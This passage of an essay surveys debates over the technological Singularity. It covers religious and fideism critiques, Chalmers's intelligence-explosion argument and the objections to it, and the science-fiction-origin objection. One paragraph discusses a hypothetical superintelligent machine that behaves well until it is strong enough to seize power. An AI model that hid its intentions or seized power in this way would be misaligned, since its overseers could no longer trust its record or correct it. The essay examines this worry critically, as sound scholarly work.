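- Fideism accepts the claim with little or no evidence. At least one premise in every argument for it is no more likely to be true than false.

They took the degrees of support from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. If the reasons for a claim outweigh the reasons against it, the claim may be probable, beyond reasonable doubt, evident or certain.

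They applied these standards to a modern version of Good's argument, which says that people will create human-level AI, that this AI will create AI above the human level, and that the latter will create superintelligence. The argument is valid, so only its premises can be disputed. They argued that the first premise is not certain, because one can suppose without contradiction that the brain computes things no ordinary computer can, and they did not think anyone had refuted this beyond reasonable doubt. The premise is not evident either, since nobody can see such machines coming.

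They also denied that it was probable. In 2012 a toddler was far better at conversation than any computer. No machine could write a program from the mathematical specification of a function, even one from an introductory programming class. They had also searched advocates' writings for an account of what a machine above the human level could do that people cannot, and found none. They concluded that believers were fideists, but said that this did not make the belief false.

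In a comment on the essay, Vinge replied that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics, and that planners have to consider several scenarios and watch for symptoms and benchmarks of each. He thought the programming test sounded achievable with the computers of the time. Language models now routinely pass tests of this sort, so one of the essay's main reasons for calling the first premise improbable no longer holds. This shows that believers and sceptics could settle at least part of the dispute by observation, though it does not make the later premises any more certain.

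The three standards also leave little room for partial belief. If each of the three premises has a 70 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, each is "probable", but the chance that all three are true is only 34 per cent. Someone who gave the Singularity a one-in-three chance on such grounds would not be relying on faith, and might reasonably prepare for it. The charge fits people who are sure of the outcome much better than people who consider it a serious possibility.

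### Gnostics and cosmic evolution

In *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017), the French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia compared the idea of the Singularity to Gnosticism. The Gnostics, religious groups of the first centuries AD, taught that a false or inferior god had made the material world, and that secret knowledge could free the spirit trapped in it. Ganascia saw similarities in the wish to correct a botched nature through technology, the sharp separation of mind from matter, and the break in time after which a truer order begins. He also thought that Singularity authors, like the Gnostics, told stories where they should have given arguments.

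The parallel is only partial, because Gnostics hoped to leave the material universe, while Kurzweil wants to fill it with intelligence until it "wakes up". Ganascia argued against the forecast on other grounds, chiefly that Moore's law need not continue and that faster hardware does not produce an autonomous machine. He also suggested a motive unrelated to fear of death, which is that warning of danger makes technology companies look indispensable. He compared companies that warn of dangerous AI while building it to firefighters who start fires.

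Scholars have likened the Singularity to very different religious beliefs. Geraci compares it to apocalyptic beliefs, Proudfoot to those of rabbis and saints, and Ganascia to those of the Gnostics. The Singularity may have inherited something from each, or any hopeful story about escaping death may resemble many religions. Evidence of borrowing would help to decide between these explanations.

In *Virtual Immortality* (2021), which grew out of a German study of 2004, the scholar of religion Oliver Krüger separated transhumanists, who want to improve human beings, from posthumanists such as Moravec, Tipler and Kurzweil, who expect machines to succeed humans. He traced posthumanist ideas to the Enlightenment's belief in progress, to cybernetics, which describes organisms and machines alike as systems that process information, and to the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Teilhard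 believed that evolution was moving towards an "Omega Point" in God, and Tipler adopted the term, so a religious source is documented in this case. But much of what Krüger found is secular, so the history of posthumanism can't be reduced to Christian ideas restated in technical terms.

### Which version the parallels fit

The table compares four common parallels with two versions of the claim.

| Claimed parallel | Kurzweil's version | Good's version |
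|---|---|---|
| An imminent date | Yes: 2029 for human-level AI, 2045 for the Singularity | Only as a guess added to the argument |
| A break in history | Yes: a "rupture in the fabric of human history" | Yes: machines leave human intelligence far behind |
| Release from the body | Yes: people live on as software | No |
| A community of believers | Not part of the claim | Not part of the claim |

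Only the break in history is essential to both versions, and it is the least distinctively religious of the four, since historians describe the coming of farming and of industry in similar terms. Proudfoot's comparison relies mostly on release from the body, and Geraci's relies on it for much of its case, but Good doesn't mention it in his argument. Showing that Kurzweil offers a kind of salvation therefore tells us very little about whether a machine can design a machine better than itself.

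The last parallel is not part of either version, because a forecast can be true without a community forming around it. Communities have formed nevertheless. Singler, who studies religion and AI, describes groups that aim to perfect human rationality and mock religious believers as "Goddists", yet return to religious stories and images themselves. One Facebook group asked its members to send out "Singularity messages" on the first day of every month, at 20:45 or earlier, in the belief that greater awareness would bring the Singularity sooner. This is good evidence of religious behaviour in that group, but little evidence about engineers who have never heard of it.

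### Resemblance and truth

The legal philosopher John Danaher, in an essay for the IEET, a technology ethics institute, observes that comparisons with religion are common in this debate and seem intended to be pejorative. Not everyone takes them that way. Cannon, a Mormon who welcomes both the Singularity and religion, has no reason to be embarrassed by the comparison. In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* (2011), he agrees with a magazine writer that the Singularity is not in itself a religion and is compatible with religious views.

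A claim's resemblance to apocalyptic religion is poor evidence about whether it is true. Warnings about nuclear war and climate change also describe a coming catastrophe, a break in history and a need for people to change their ways, but that doesn't make them false. People believe those warnings because of test explosions and temperature records, and Singularity advocates still need to produce measurements of their own.

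Many advocates expect harm, too. Vinge predicted the end of the human era and asked whether people could survive it, and Good thought the machines might exterminate us. These predictions still resemble religion, since religious apocalypses are full of destruction, but they weaken the argument that people believe in the singularity because it comforts them. Fear of death cannot easily explain why someone would believe that machines may soon kill everyone. Other motives might, such as the sense of importance that comes with sounding an alarm, but a critic would need evidence that a particular person has them. Vinge gave some evidence about himself when he wrote that he suspected he had been looking for conclusions that met an inner need.

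The scholars have shown that Kurzweil, Moravec and Tipler use religious rhetoric, writing freely of spirit, transcendence and resurrection. Thelot (2026) extends the comparison in *The AI Apocalypse*, applying Geraci's account to their successors. Readers who notice such language have reason to check whether the argument still works without it, especially when an author forecasts that a rescue will arrive within his own lifetime.

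Kurzweil's forecasts about ageing show how a believer can handle a missed date. *Machines of Loving Grace* recounts that in 2009 he claimed technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty by 2024, and that it did not. In 2024 he told an audience that by 2029 people who were "diligent" would get back a full year of life expectancy for every year that passed, and that after 2029 they would get back more than a year. This forecast can be tested against death rates. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so the death rate at each age would have to fall by about 8 per cent a year to hold one person's risk steady. But a defender can say that anyone who dies was not "diligent" enough. Kurzweil has not treated all his dates this way, since he has kept to 2029 and 2045.

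Geraci's comparison in *Engineering Prophecies* bears more directly on whether the Singularity will happen. He remarks that the apocalypses in prophetic books have a poor record of coming true, and that the step from better email software or robot navigation to godlike machines is larger than advocates acknowledge. The record is a fair reason to start with a low estimate for any prediction that the world will be transformed by a given date. How low depends on whether the Singularity belongs with scriptural prophecies or with technological forecasts, some of which have succeeded, and similar imagery cannot settle that question.

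Danaher's own analogy is with sceptical theists, theologians who answer the problem of evil by saying that God may have reasons we cannot grasp, so suffering that looks pointless is no evidence against him. Danaher saw similar reasoning in people who warn that a superintelligent machine might behave well until it was strong enough to seize power. On that view, years of good behaviour would be no evidence that the machine was safe. The worry has some basis, since human conspirators behave this way. But anyone who holds it has to name an observation that would distinguish a safe machine from one that is waiting, perhaps by examining its internal workings. Otherwise, no record of good behaviour could count against the warning.

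## Philosophers examine the argument, 2009–2024

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers asked why academics had mostly left the intelligence explosion to internet forums and popular books. He suggested that the idea's "highly speculative flavour" had put them off. He thought this was a shame, because the event would matter enormously if it happened. In response, he set out the argument as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He did not claim that the argument was a knockdown proof.

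### Three premises

Chalmers used "singularity" for Good's mechanism alone, whether or not growth becomes infinite. His argument has three premises.

1. There will be AI, before long and absent defeaters. By "AI" he means artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's, and by "before long" he means within centuries.

2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after and absent defeaters. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "soon after" means within decades.

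3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, again soon after and absent defeaters. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

It follows that, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ "before too long", a period that adds the other three together.

These time limits are looser than those of Vinge and Kurzweil, who thought in decades. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him, though he gave it a better than even chance before 2100. He thought the main obstacle was software, so he did not extrapolate from faster chips. If a forecast allows centuries, nobody now alive is likely to see it refuted. The second and third premises are easier to check because their time limits start from an observable event. The second premise would be false if human-level AI had existed for fifty years, nobody had hindered its development,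 and no machine had outdone the best human minds.

A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers's examples include nuclear war, a shortage of resources, a ban, and reluctance, which might also affect machines asked to build their successors. He considered reluctance and deliberate prevention the most likely. When he discussed this at West Point, the American military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that their government would not stop the research, because stopping would only make a foreign power more likely to succeed first.

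### Support for the premises

Chalmers gave two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will learn to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such an emulation would be AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Critics such as Searle hold that even a perfect emulation might lack a mind. Chalmers answered that his argument needs only intelligent behaviour, since a machine that acted superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

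Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in the argument from evolution. Observers can only exist where intelligence has evolved, so its evolution on Earth does not show that the process is easy. Replying to critics in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers accepted that such doubts left evolution in a secondary role and made emulation his main argument.

That makes premise 2 harder to support. Chalmers argued that engineers would probably produce AI by an "extendible" method, one they could easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary programs and learning algorithms tend to be extendible. Brain emulation is not, because once a copy is accurate, making it more accurate does not make it more intelligent. He acknowledged this and replied that emulated brains, running fast or in large numbers, would help people find an extendible method. This is plausible, but it adds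 a step that could fail, and premise 2 needs that step if AI comes from brain emulation, as in his best argument for premise 1.

Premise 3 is a more precise version of Good's argument. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, and let δ be the amount by which its intelligence exceeds its creator's. If every machine in the series can create another that is more intelligent by at least δ, the series will eventually reach AI++. This depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportional gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold until the series reaches AI++. If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, and AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, that takes 49 generations. If the gains keep halving instead, the series levels off far below AI++.

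Chalmers also restated the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing. This version needs an ability, G, such that systems with more G can build systems with more G still. It also needs an ability that people care about, H, which rises when G does. Programming might serve as G and some kind of reasoning as H. The argument fails for any H that does not rise with G, and a machine may become a superb programmer without getting better at making peace. This version is easier to test than the original, since researchers can measure programming ability without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

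### Infinitely many machines in four years

Chalmers used an example to show what a singularity in the strict mathematical sense would look like. Suppose that a machine takes two years to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. The successor does the same amount of thinking in one year, and its own successor does it in six months. The total time is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

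After n generations, 4/2^n years remain. Infinitely many generations therefore fit into four years, and both speed and intelligence pass every finite level.

Chalmers conceded that the laws of physics rule this out. Relativity and quantum mechanics limit what any computer can do, and even without those limits, a finite supply of energy would stop the series. But he thought the human brain was probably nowhere near the physical limits, so machines might still go far beyond it in a short time.

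A limit on speed makes little difference to the example. A hundredfold gain in intelligence takes 49 generations, by which time the machines would be about 560 trillion times as fast as the first. If hardware instead stopped improving after a millionfold gain in speed, which takes twenty generations, each later generation would take about a minute, and the remaining 29 would take about half an hour in total.

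A fixed delay makes much more difference, because the example reaches infinity only by assuming that nothing except thinking takes time. If every generation also needed a month to build and test its hardware, 49 generations would take about eight years, and growth in intelligence would settle at 10 per cent a month, which is only exponential.

### Pigliucci's objections

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in New York in 2009 and attacked it that year in a blog post, which IEET reposted in 2014. He wrote that Chalmers read too much science fiction and could not shake off the suspension of disbelief it requires, but his objections do not depend on that remark.

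Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ and AI++. An audience member's notes on another talk from that year, *David Chalmers* (2009), include short definitions of all three, as does the published paper. But the definition of AI++ relies on a comparison with a mouse, which gives no unit for measuring how far a machine has got. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who agreed with most of Chalmers's paper, made a similar point in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He imagined a society of software minds that all speed up together. They might notice no change, while their activity came to look like random noise to people outside. He asked whether an explosion that nobody experienced would have happened at all. Chalmers answered that the minds could compare themselves with processes that had not sped up, and that better algorithms would probably bring noticeable changes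 in kind. Pigliucci's complaint holds for AI++, since the claim about it is too vague to test as it stands. It has less force against AI+, because people can compare a machine with the best human experts.

Pigliucci also accused Chalmers of giving no reasons for his premises and leaving others to prove him wrong. Chalmers does argue for each premise in the paper, though his argument for the proportionality thesis is very short. Where the charge is fair, it shows that a premise is unsupported, not that it is false.

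His objection to the defeaters is more serious. If anything that stops the development of AI counts as a defeater, Chalmers has claimed only that the Singularity will happen unless something prevents it. Chalmers's definition is narrower, because a defeater must block the use of an ability that already exists. If engineers tried for centuries and failed because the task was beyond them, there would be no defeater, so the argument would be wrong. But Chalmers admitted in a note that the line is blurred. A shortage of energy might count as an obstacle that kept engineers from using their ability, or as a sign that they never had it. In such cases the claim is too vague to test unless its advocates say in advance which shortages count as defeaters.

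Pigliucci also objected that Chalmers was extrapolating from the growth of computing power. Richard Brown, a philosopher who had heard the same talk, replied in *The Singularity, Again* that the argument rested on what evolution had achieved. Chalmers's paper supports Brown, since it rejects hardware trends as a guide, so this objection fails. Pigliucci's remark that AI had made little progress after decades of work was a judgement about the systems of 2009 and no longer describes the field.

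### Essays and rebuttals

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* invited commentaries on the paper and received 26. By Chalmers's count, about four agreed that a singularity was likely, about eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven were wholly sceptical. Only three of those last seven engaged with his premises in detail. He was mildly disappointed that nobody had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he suspected that his argument's success depended largely on it.

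The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2012) objected in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that he had defined the series so that every step is at least δ. This reply answers the logical point, but it does not show that some machine will always be able to take the next step. McDermott's objection therefore leaves premise 3 unsupported but does not show that it is false.

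A teacher in an audience at Berkeley raised a similar doubt by parodying Good's argument, and Chalmers thought the parody deserved reflection. Suppose we train a "superteacher" who surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so the superteacher could train an even better one, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and that the limits of the brain would eventually reduce the gains. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone cannot establish an explosion. Advocates also need evidence that designing machines differs from teaching people in the relevant way.

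*Singularity Hypotheses*, the 2012 volume edited by Eden and colleagues, made such exchanges part of its format by following essays with short critical responses. Its online table of contents lists an essay by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon on the evidence for an intelligence explosion as chapter 2, and Robin Hanson's response as chapter 2A. One part of the book collects sceptical contributions, including the two essays on faith and pieces by Modis and a panel of the main American association of AI researchers. On the book's website, Eden and colleagues said the essays would help restate the hypothesis as a "coherent and falsifiable conjecture".

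The format ensured that readers met an objection soon after each claim, though a response of a few pages cannot test a hypothesis. Eden and colleagues' book seems to have helped make the subject respectable, so that academics could discuss the idea without believing it. In an endorsement printed by the publisher, Hutter wrote that the Singularity had finally become an acceptable topic for science and philosophy. Hutter was sympathetic and endorsements are advertising, but the journal *Minds and Machines* also reviewed the book in 2014. The idea was still associated with fiction, however, and in 2016 the philosopher Susan Schneider reprinted Chalmers's paper in an anthology called *Science Fiction and Philosophy*.

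### Walsh's six arguments

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) predicted that machines would surpass human intelligence within thirty or forty years. He was therefore more confident about AI+ than Chalmers had been, but he gave six arguments for doubting that runaway growth would follow.

Walsh adapted a remark of Vinge's to argue that a faster-thinking dog would still be unlikely to play chess. This shows that faster chips alone do not support the claim. It does not affect Chalmers's premises, because he had stipulated that speed by itself does not count as intelligence. But he also thought that speed could matter a great deal. A being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years would be far beyond us, even with methods no better than ours.

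Walsh's second argument was that human intelligence is one point on a wide range, and nothing marks it as the point where rapid growth begins. Advocates may answer that only people can design new intelligence, but he objected that this assumes people are intelligent enough to start the process, which advocates still need to show. He allowed that there might be a tipping point at some other level, so his argument does not rule out an intelligence explosion.

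Walsh thought one of his strongest arguments was that being able to do a task differs from being able to get better at it. Chalmers had written that people would probably improve an AI's learning algorithm soon after building it. Walsh replied that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had become much better at recognising speech and images but had not improved deep learning itself. Human researchers had made those improvements. He was describing the systems of 2016, before AI did some of the work of AI research, so his observation is no longer good evidence. The distinction still holds, though, and premise 2 remains unsupported until someone shows that machines are good at design in particular.

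Walsh's fourth argument, like McDermott's objection, was diminishing returns. He also cited the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding a natural system requires more specialised knowledge than the one before. Chalmers had already called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. Measurements showing that gains diminish would refute premise 3, but Walsh showed only that gains might diminish.

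Fifth, intelligence may be limited by physics or by its own complexity. Walsh admitted that he saw no reason to place such a limit close to the human level, but he also saw none to place it far above. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the maximum. Any limit would refute endless growth, but only a low one would refute the claim that there will be AI++.

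The last argument concerns problems that faster computers barely help solve. If a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, a computer a thousand times as fast can solve problems only about ten units larger in the same time. This does not disprove the claim, because Chalmers defined AI++ by comparison with people, who struggle with the same problems.

Before his six arguments, Walsh noted that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line if one measures intelligence on a logarithmic scale. He called this a quibble. Chalmers had also noted that his own argument works for some measures and fails for others, and asked only for a measure that fits our intuitive judgements. The problem is more serious than a quibble, because until advocates choose a scale, nobody can say whether the growth of intelligence is accelerating, and the claim is too vague to test.

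### Thorstad's five reasons

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) granted for the sake of argument that machines might approach human intelligence, but gave five reasons to doubt that their intelligence would then grow explosively.

The first reason is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. This reason sets a standard of evidence for the hypothesis but isn't evidence against it. It also applies more strongly to Bostrom than to Chalmers, who allowed decades for premise 3. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would grow a thousandfold in twenty years, even if the doubling time never shortened.

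The second is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad reports that a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Moore's law continued from 1971 to 2014 only because companies increased their spending and staff enough to offset an eighteenfold fall in research productivity.

But the same figures show that falling productivity does not have to stop growth. Doubling every two years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million over those 43 years. To sustain that pace, research effort needed to grow only about as fast as the fifth root of the transistor count. If machines did the research and their ability to design chips rose faster than that, the doublings would speed up. Thorstad's objection therefore shows that the hypothesis is unsupported without a comparison of these two rates, but not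 that it is false. Researchers later tried to make this comparison for AI research.

His third reason is that one slow step can hold up a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a computation without limit but not the rest, the whole can never run more than ten times as fast. If such slow steps were unavoidable, they would make a rapid explosion impossible, but a new design might do without them.

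The fourth reason is that growth runs into physical constraints. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Chalmers had accepted that such limits exist, so the dispute is about how far away they are. Thorstad said his reasons did not make an explosion physically impossible.

Finally, Thorstad argued that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cited a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, which found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance.

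This is good evidence against the view that intelligence will rise in proportion to hardware. However, the figures for chess and Go are less clear than they look, because the standard ratings are logarithmic. Leaving draws aside, each extra 400 points in chess multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in those odds. Thorstad reasonably invited advocates to propose a better measure. His evidence also covers only how performance responded to computing power up to about 2022, so it doesn't show what happens when AI systems do the research.

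Thorstad wrote that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". His reasons support his more cautious conclusion, that it would be inappropriate for now to place substantial confidence in the hypothesis, but they do not show that it is false.

### Two defences of rapid growth

Thorstad then examined Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments for rapid growth. Chalmers had defended the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He said that a relatively small difference in design ability had led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important.

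Thorstad objected that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so it is weak evidence about whether gains would continue after many rounds of improvement. The example also equates intelligence with the ability to design, though some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. It is also unclear whether Turing's machines could design anything, so the example does not include even one complete round of machines improving machines. This criticism succeeds and leaves the proportionality thesis unsupported. Chalmers had admitted in 2012 that he had no knockdown argument that AI++ was possible.

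In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed that

dI/dt = O/R

where I is intelligence, O is the effort that goes into improving it, weighted by quality, and R is "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also falls in proportion to 1/I, growth is hyperbolic. Some of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance were realistic but modest, such as training a system on more data. In Thorstad's view others merely restated the hope for an explosion, such as the suggestion that a single clever idea in software might be enough.

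Bostrom based the hyperbolic case on Moore's law. If computer capacity doubles every eighteen months under constant effort, each unit of improvement must be getting easier. Thorstad replied that effort had not been constant and that capacity is not the same as intelligence.

Thorstad's first reply is weaker than it looks. Between 1971 and 2014 the required effort rose eighteenfold, but the number of transistors gained each year rose about three millionfold. The effort for each extra transistor fell by a factor of more than 150,000, so recalcitrance measured in transistors did fall steeply. His second reply is much stronger. If intelligence rises only with the logarithm of the number of transistors, steady doublings add the same amount of intelligence every year, and each unit came to require eighteen times as much effort. The history of computer chips therefore supports Bostrom's model if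 intelligence is measured in transistors, but contradicts it if intelligence is measured by their logarithm. Choosing between these scales would require measuring how much better AI systems become at AI research as they improve.

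## Does an origin in science fiction count against the idea? The dispute from 2014 to 2026

While philosophers argued about premises, much of the dispute in the press was about where the idea had come from. The science-fiction objection holds that the Singularity deserves little credence because it began in science fiction and its advocates describe it in the genre's images. The journalist Erik Sofge made a forceful case of this kind in 2014, in Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.*, part of a series on myths about robots. Set out as premises, his argument runs:

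1. A science-fiction writer proposed the Singularity.
2. Its advocates describe the consequences in the language and imagery of science fiction.
3. Science-fiction writers skip the step at which a machine becomes intelligent, and treat that step as bound to happen.
4. Believers skip it too. They expect sheer processing power to produce intelligence, without evidence that it will.
5. Researchers who put dates on human-level machines have been badly wrong.

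Sofge concluded that belief in the Singularity is a kind of faith based on science fiction. He acknowledged that a breakthrough might come, and he did not claim that machine intelligence is impossible.

His examples illustrate the skipped step well. The villain of Vinge's "True Names" is a security program that an American intelligence agency abandoned ten years earlier. Vinge describes the final battle at length but covers the program's origin in a few paragraphs, where a character explains that a leftover piece of code slowly grew. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an American and a Soviet defence computer exchange messages that the audience never sees, and within minutes they merge into one mind. The only explanation in the first *Terminator* film is that its military computer "got smart". The writers had an obvious reason to leave these gaps, since nobody could have told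 them how to build the machine and the plot did not require it. The gaps count against the Singularity only if its advocates also skip this step.

Some proponents of the Singularity did skip the step of explaining what would cause it. Fisher and Severini point out that in his 1983 column Vinge called the technical process behind it unpredictable and "not important". He was surer of the event than of its cause. The charge fits Good and Chalmers less well, because both described how it might happen, though their accounts may be wrong. Good sketched a neural network that would learn from reward and punishment, and Chalmers rejected hardware trends as a guide and argued from brain emulation instead.

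Missed dates are also relevant evidence. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, said in 1970 that human-level machines were three to eight years away. This record is a good reason to distrust predicted dates, but a weaker reason to doubt the events themselves, because a computer did eventually beat the champion.

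Language models have since weakened Sofge's remaining evidence. He thought that nearly every path to superhuman machines depended on understanding the human brain, and language models have weakened that claim as they did Horgan's about the neural code. He also quoted the novelist and technologist Ramez Naam as saying that engineers were only building better specialised systems, but a single language model can write, translate and program.

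The missing evidence and the failed predictions of when the singularity would happen would support a sceptical conclusion even if the idea had no link to fiction. Vinge, who named the idea, wrote science fiction, but neither that fact nor the images people use for the singularity would justify scepticism alone. Sofge himself noted that Vinge had traced the idea back to von Neumann, which weakens the claim that a science-fiction writer proposed it.

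### Dvorsky and Naam

George Dvorsky, a futurist who wrote for the website io9, objected to Sofge's article because he thought that speculative fiction had predictive power and that technology might escape human understanding and control. He invited Naam to debate him, and their exchange in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?* quickly moved away from fiction.

Testing the claim about predictive power requires counting failures as well as successes. In *The Singularity Isn’t Simple! (However We Look at It)*, the computer scientist Vic Grout (2018) distinguishes predictions that came true, predictions that failed, and developments that the forecaster missed, and he applies these categories equally to novelists and professional futurists. He credits *Star Trek*, first broadcast in 1966, with video calls, portable memory units and computers that respond to speech. Its writers were wrong,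 at least so far, about warp drives, transporters and a society without money, and they seem to have missed the internet. Michael Moorcock missed it too, in novels set millions of years in the future. His characters can do almost anything, but to find out what is happening on the other side of the planet, they make a flying machine and go there.

Grout also separates a prediction's accuracy from its justification. Until a forecast's date arrives, people can judge only the reasons for it. A novelist's lucky guess may prove accurate without any justification. Dvorsky's appeal to the successes of fiction therefore does little to support the Singularity, and the idea's origin in science fiction does little to refute it.

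Sofge had presented Naam as a critic of the Singularity, which surprised Dvorsky. Naam replied that he was certain superhuman machine intelligence was possible in principle, whether engineers designed it or copied human minds into computers. He rejected the word "Singularity" and the speed it implied. In mathematics, he said, a singularity is what happens when someone divides by zero, whereas a machine twice as clever as a person cannot suddenly make itself infinitely clever. He added that people had begun to treat the Singularity as the answer to every problem, including illness, poverty and the climate.

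Naam anticipated Walsh's point that faster computers barely help with some hard problems. He also argued that corporations are already superhuman intelligences of a sort, and that none has undergone a runaway takeoff even though they try to grow and extend their own abilities. This example comes from observation, but people do a corporation's thinking, and their brains do not improve when the company prospers. It therefore shows little about a system whose thinking parts can be redesigned.

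Dvorsky answered that nobody was claiming infinity, only a rise to a very high level in a fairly short time, and said he was undecided even about that. He was more worried about a growing number of specialised programs that surpass people in many fields, act too fast for anyone to follow, and compete for resources. Such programs might be dangerous even if no machine reached general intelligence or designed a better successor, so his concern is a warning about control rather than a defence of Good's argument. He agreed that the word "Singularity" should be retired and suggested "Machine Intelligence Explosion" instead.

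By the end, the two men disagreed mostly about speed and about how well people could protect themselves. The idea's origin was irrelevant to both questions. Naam had also written novels about networked and uploaded minds, so a reader who discounts the Singularity because science-fiction writers promote it would have to discount his objections too.

### Film plots and hypotheses

In his 2016 report for policymakers, Eden complained that critics often attack the plots of films and think they have refuted a hypothesis. He separated the popular image of the Singularity, in which hostile robots rise up against humanity, from the versions that researchers defend. In *Terminator*, the computer Skynet hates people and hunts them down. In *The Matrix*, machines farm human bodies for electricity, though keeping people alive would take more energy than their bodies could supply. According to Eden, nearly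 all serious authors reject such malevolence as a human trait projected onto machines. They warn instead of a powerful, indifferent system that harms people while pursuing some goal, because nothing in the goal protects them.

The distinction rebuts one bad argument, since a flaw in *Terminator* is not a flaw in Good's reasoning. But Eden comes close to making his claim true by definition, because he treats rejection of the robot uprising as part of what separates a scientific account from a popular one. A forecast can also differ from every film and still lack evidence. Researchers also didn't separate scientific and popular accounts as strictly as he wanted. He reports that Stephen Hawking and his co-authors used a film to introduce their warning about AI, and he grants that some science fiction has contributed a good deal to understanding AI's risks.

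Some advocates had rejected fiction years earlier. A critic's blog post, *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), reports that "hard-core" futurists, including Yudkowsky, had begun dismissing it as an irrational way to reason about the future. Advocates who reject fiction have to defend their forecasts without it, even if, as a suspicious reader might suspect, they reject it because they are embarrassed by the idea's origins.

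Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, a thesis on the literature of the singularity, found that the novelists Charles Stross, Cory Doctorow, Ken MacLeod and others treated the idea as a flexible metaphor, open to criticism, rather than as an inevitable event. They also wrote about what might lie beyond the opaque wall that Vinge described. A reviewer in the Los Angeles Review of Books remarked that such stories look like the hardest of hard science fiction. Yet if nobody can see past the wall, one vision of what lies behind it is as good as another. The variety of these visions is a reason not to treat any of them as evidence.

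Damien Broderick surveyed the stories in *Terrible Angels* (2012), written for the journal issue on Chalmers's argument. He also recalls G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer and science-fiction writer who extended trend curves into the future. Stine published an essay in 1961 called "Science Fiction is Too Conservative", and another in 1985 saying it still was. By 1996 his projections had turned out wildly optimistic, but when Broderick asked for his current view, Stine replied that science fiction was still too conservative. The failure of his forecasts seems to have made no difference to what he believed, which is a more serious problem than his choice of genre.

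### Atomic bombs and dianetics

Two historical cases show how far Sofge's points about origin hold. In 1914 H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel in which aircraft drop "atomic bombs" on cities. Wells took the idea that atoms store enormous energy from the chemist Frederick Soddy, but he had no mechanism for releasing it, and his bombs go on exploding for weeks. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932. In September 1933, after reading that Ernest Rutherford had called the hope of atomic power "moonshine", Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A neutron has no electric charge, so it can enter an atom's nucleus easily. If some element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, each absorption could lead to two more.

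In 1933, a critic could have said of atomic bombs almost exactly what Sofge said of the Singularity. A novelist, H. G. Wells, had proposed them, described them in lurid images and skipped the step that mattered. All of this was true, yet within twelve years two atomic bombs had destroyed two cities. The critic could also have said, correctly, that there was no evidence yet, because Szilard did not know which element would work. The evidence came in 1939, after the discovery of fission, when Szilard and Walter Zinn measured neutrons coming from uranium. Szilard recalled that Wells's novel had impressed him greatly, but that he had read it only as fiction. It mattered to him later, when he assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, because Wells had shown him what such a weapon would mean.

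Dianetics, by contrast, failed when it was tested. In May 1950 John W. Campbell published a long article on it in his magazine *Astounding Science Fiction*. L. Ron Hubbard, one of his regular authors, wrote the article and presented it as fact. Hubbard claimed that the mind records painful moments, even during unconsciousness, and that erasing these "engrams" would produce a "clear", a person with perfect recall and no psychosomatic illness. That August he presented a woman as a "clear" to an audience in Los Angeles, but she could not remember the colour of his tie when he turned his back. In a 1953 doctoral study at New York University, Harvey Jay Fischer found that the therapy improved neither intelligence nor mathematical ability. In 1959 three researchers reported that they had read a passage to a man under anaesthetic and that months of dianetic sessions had failed to recover it.

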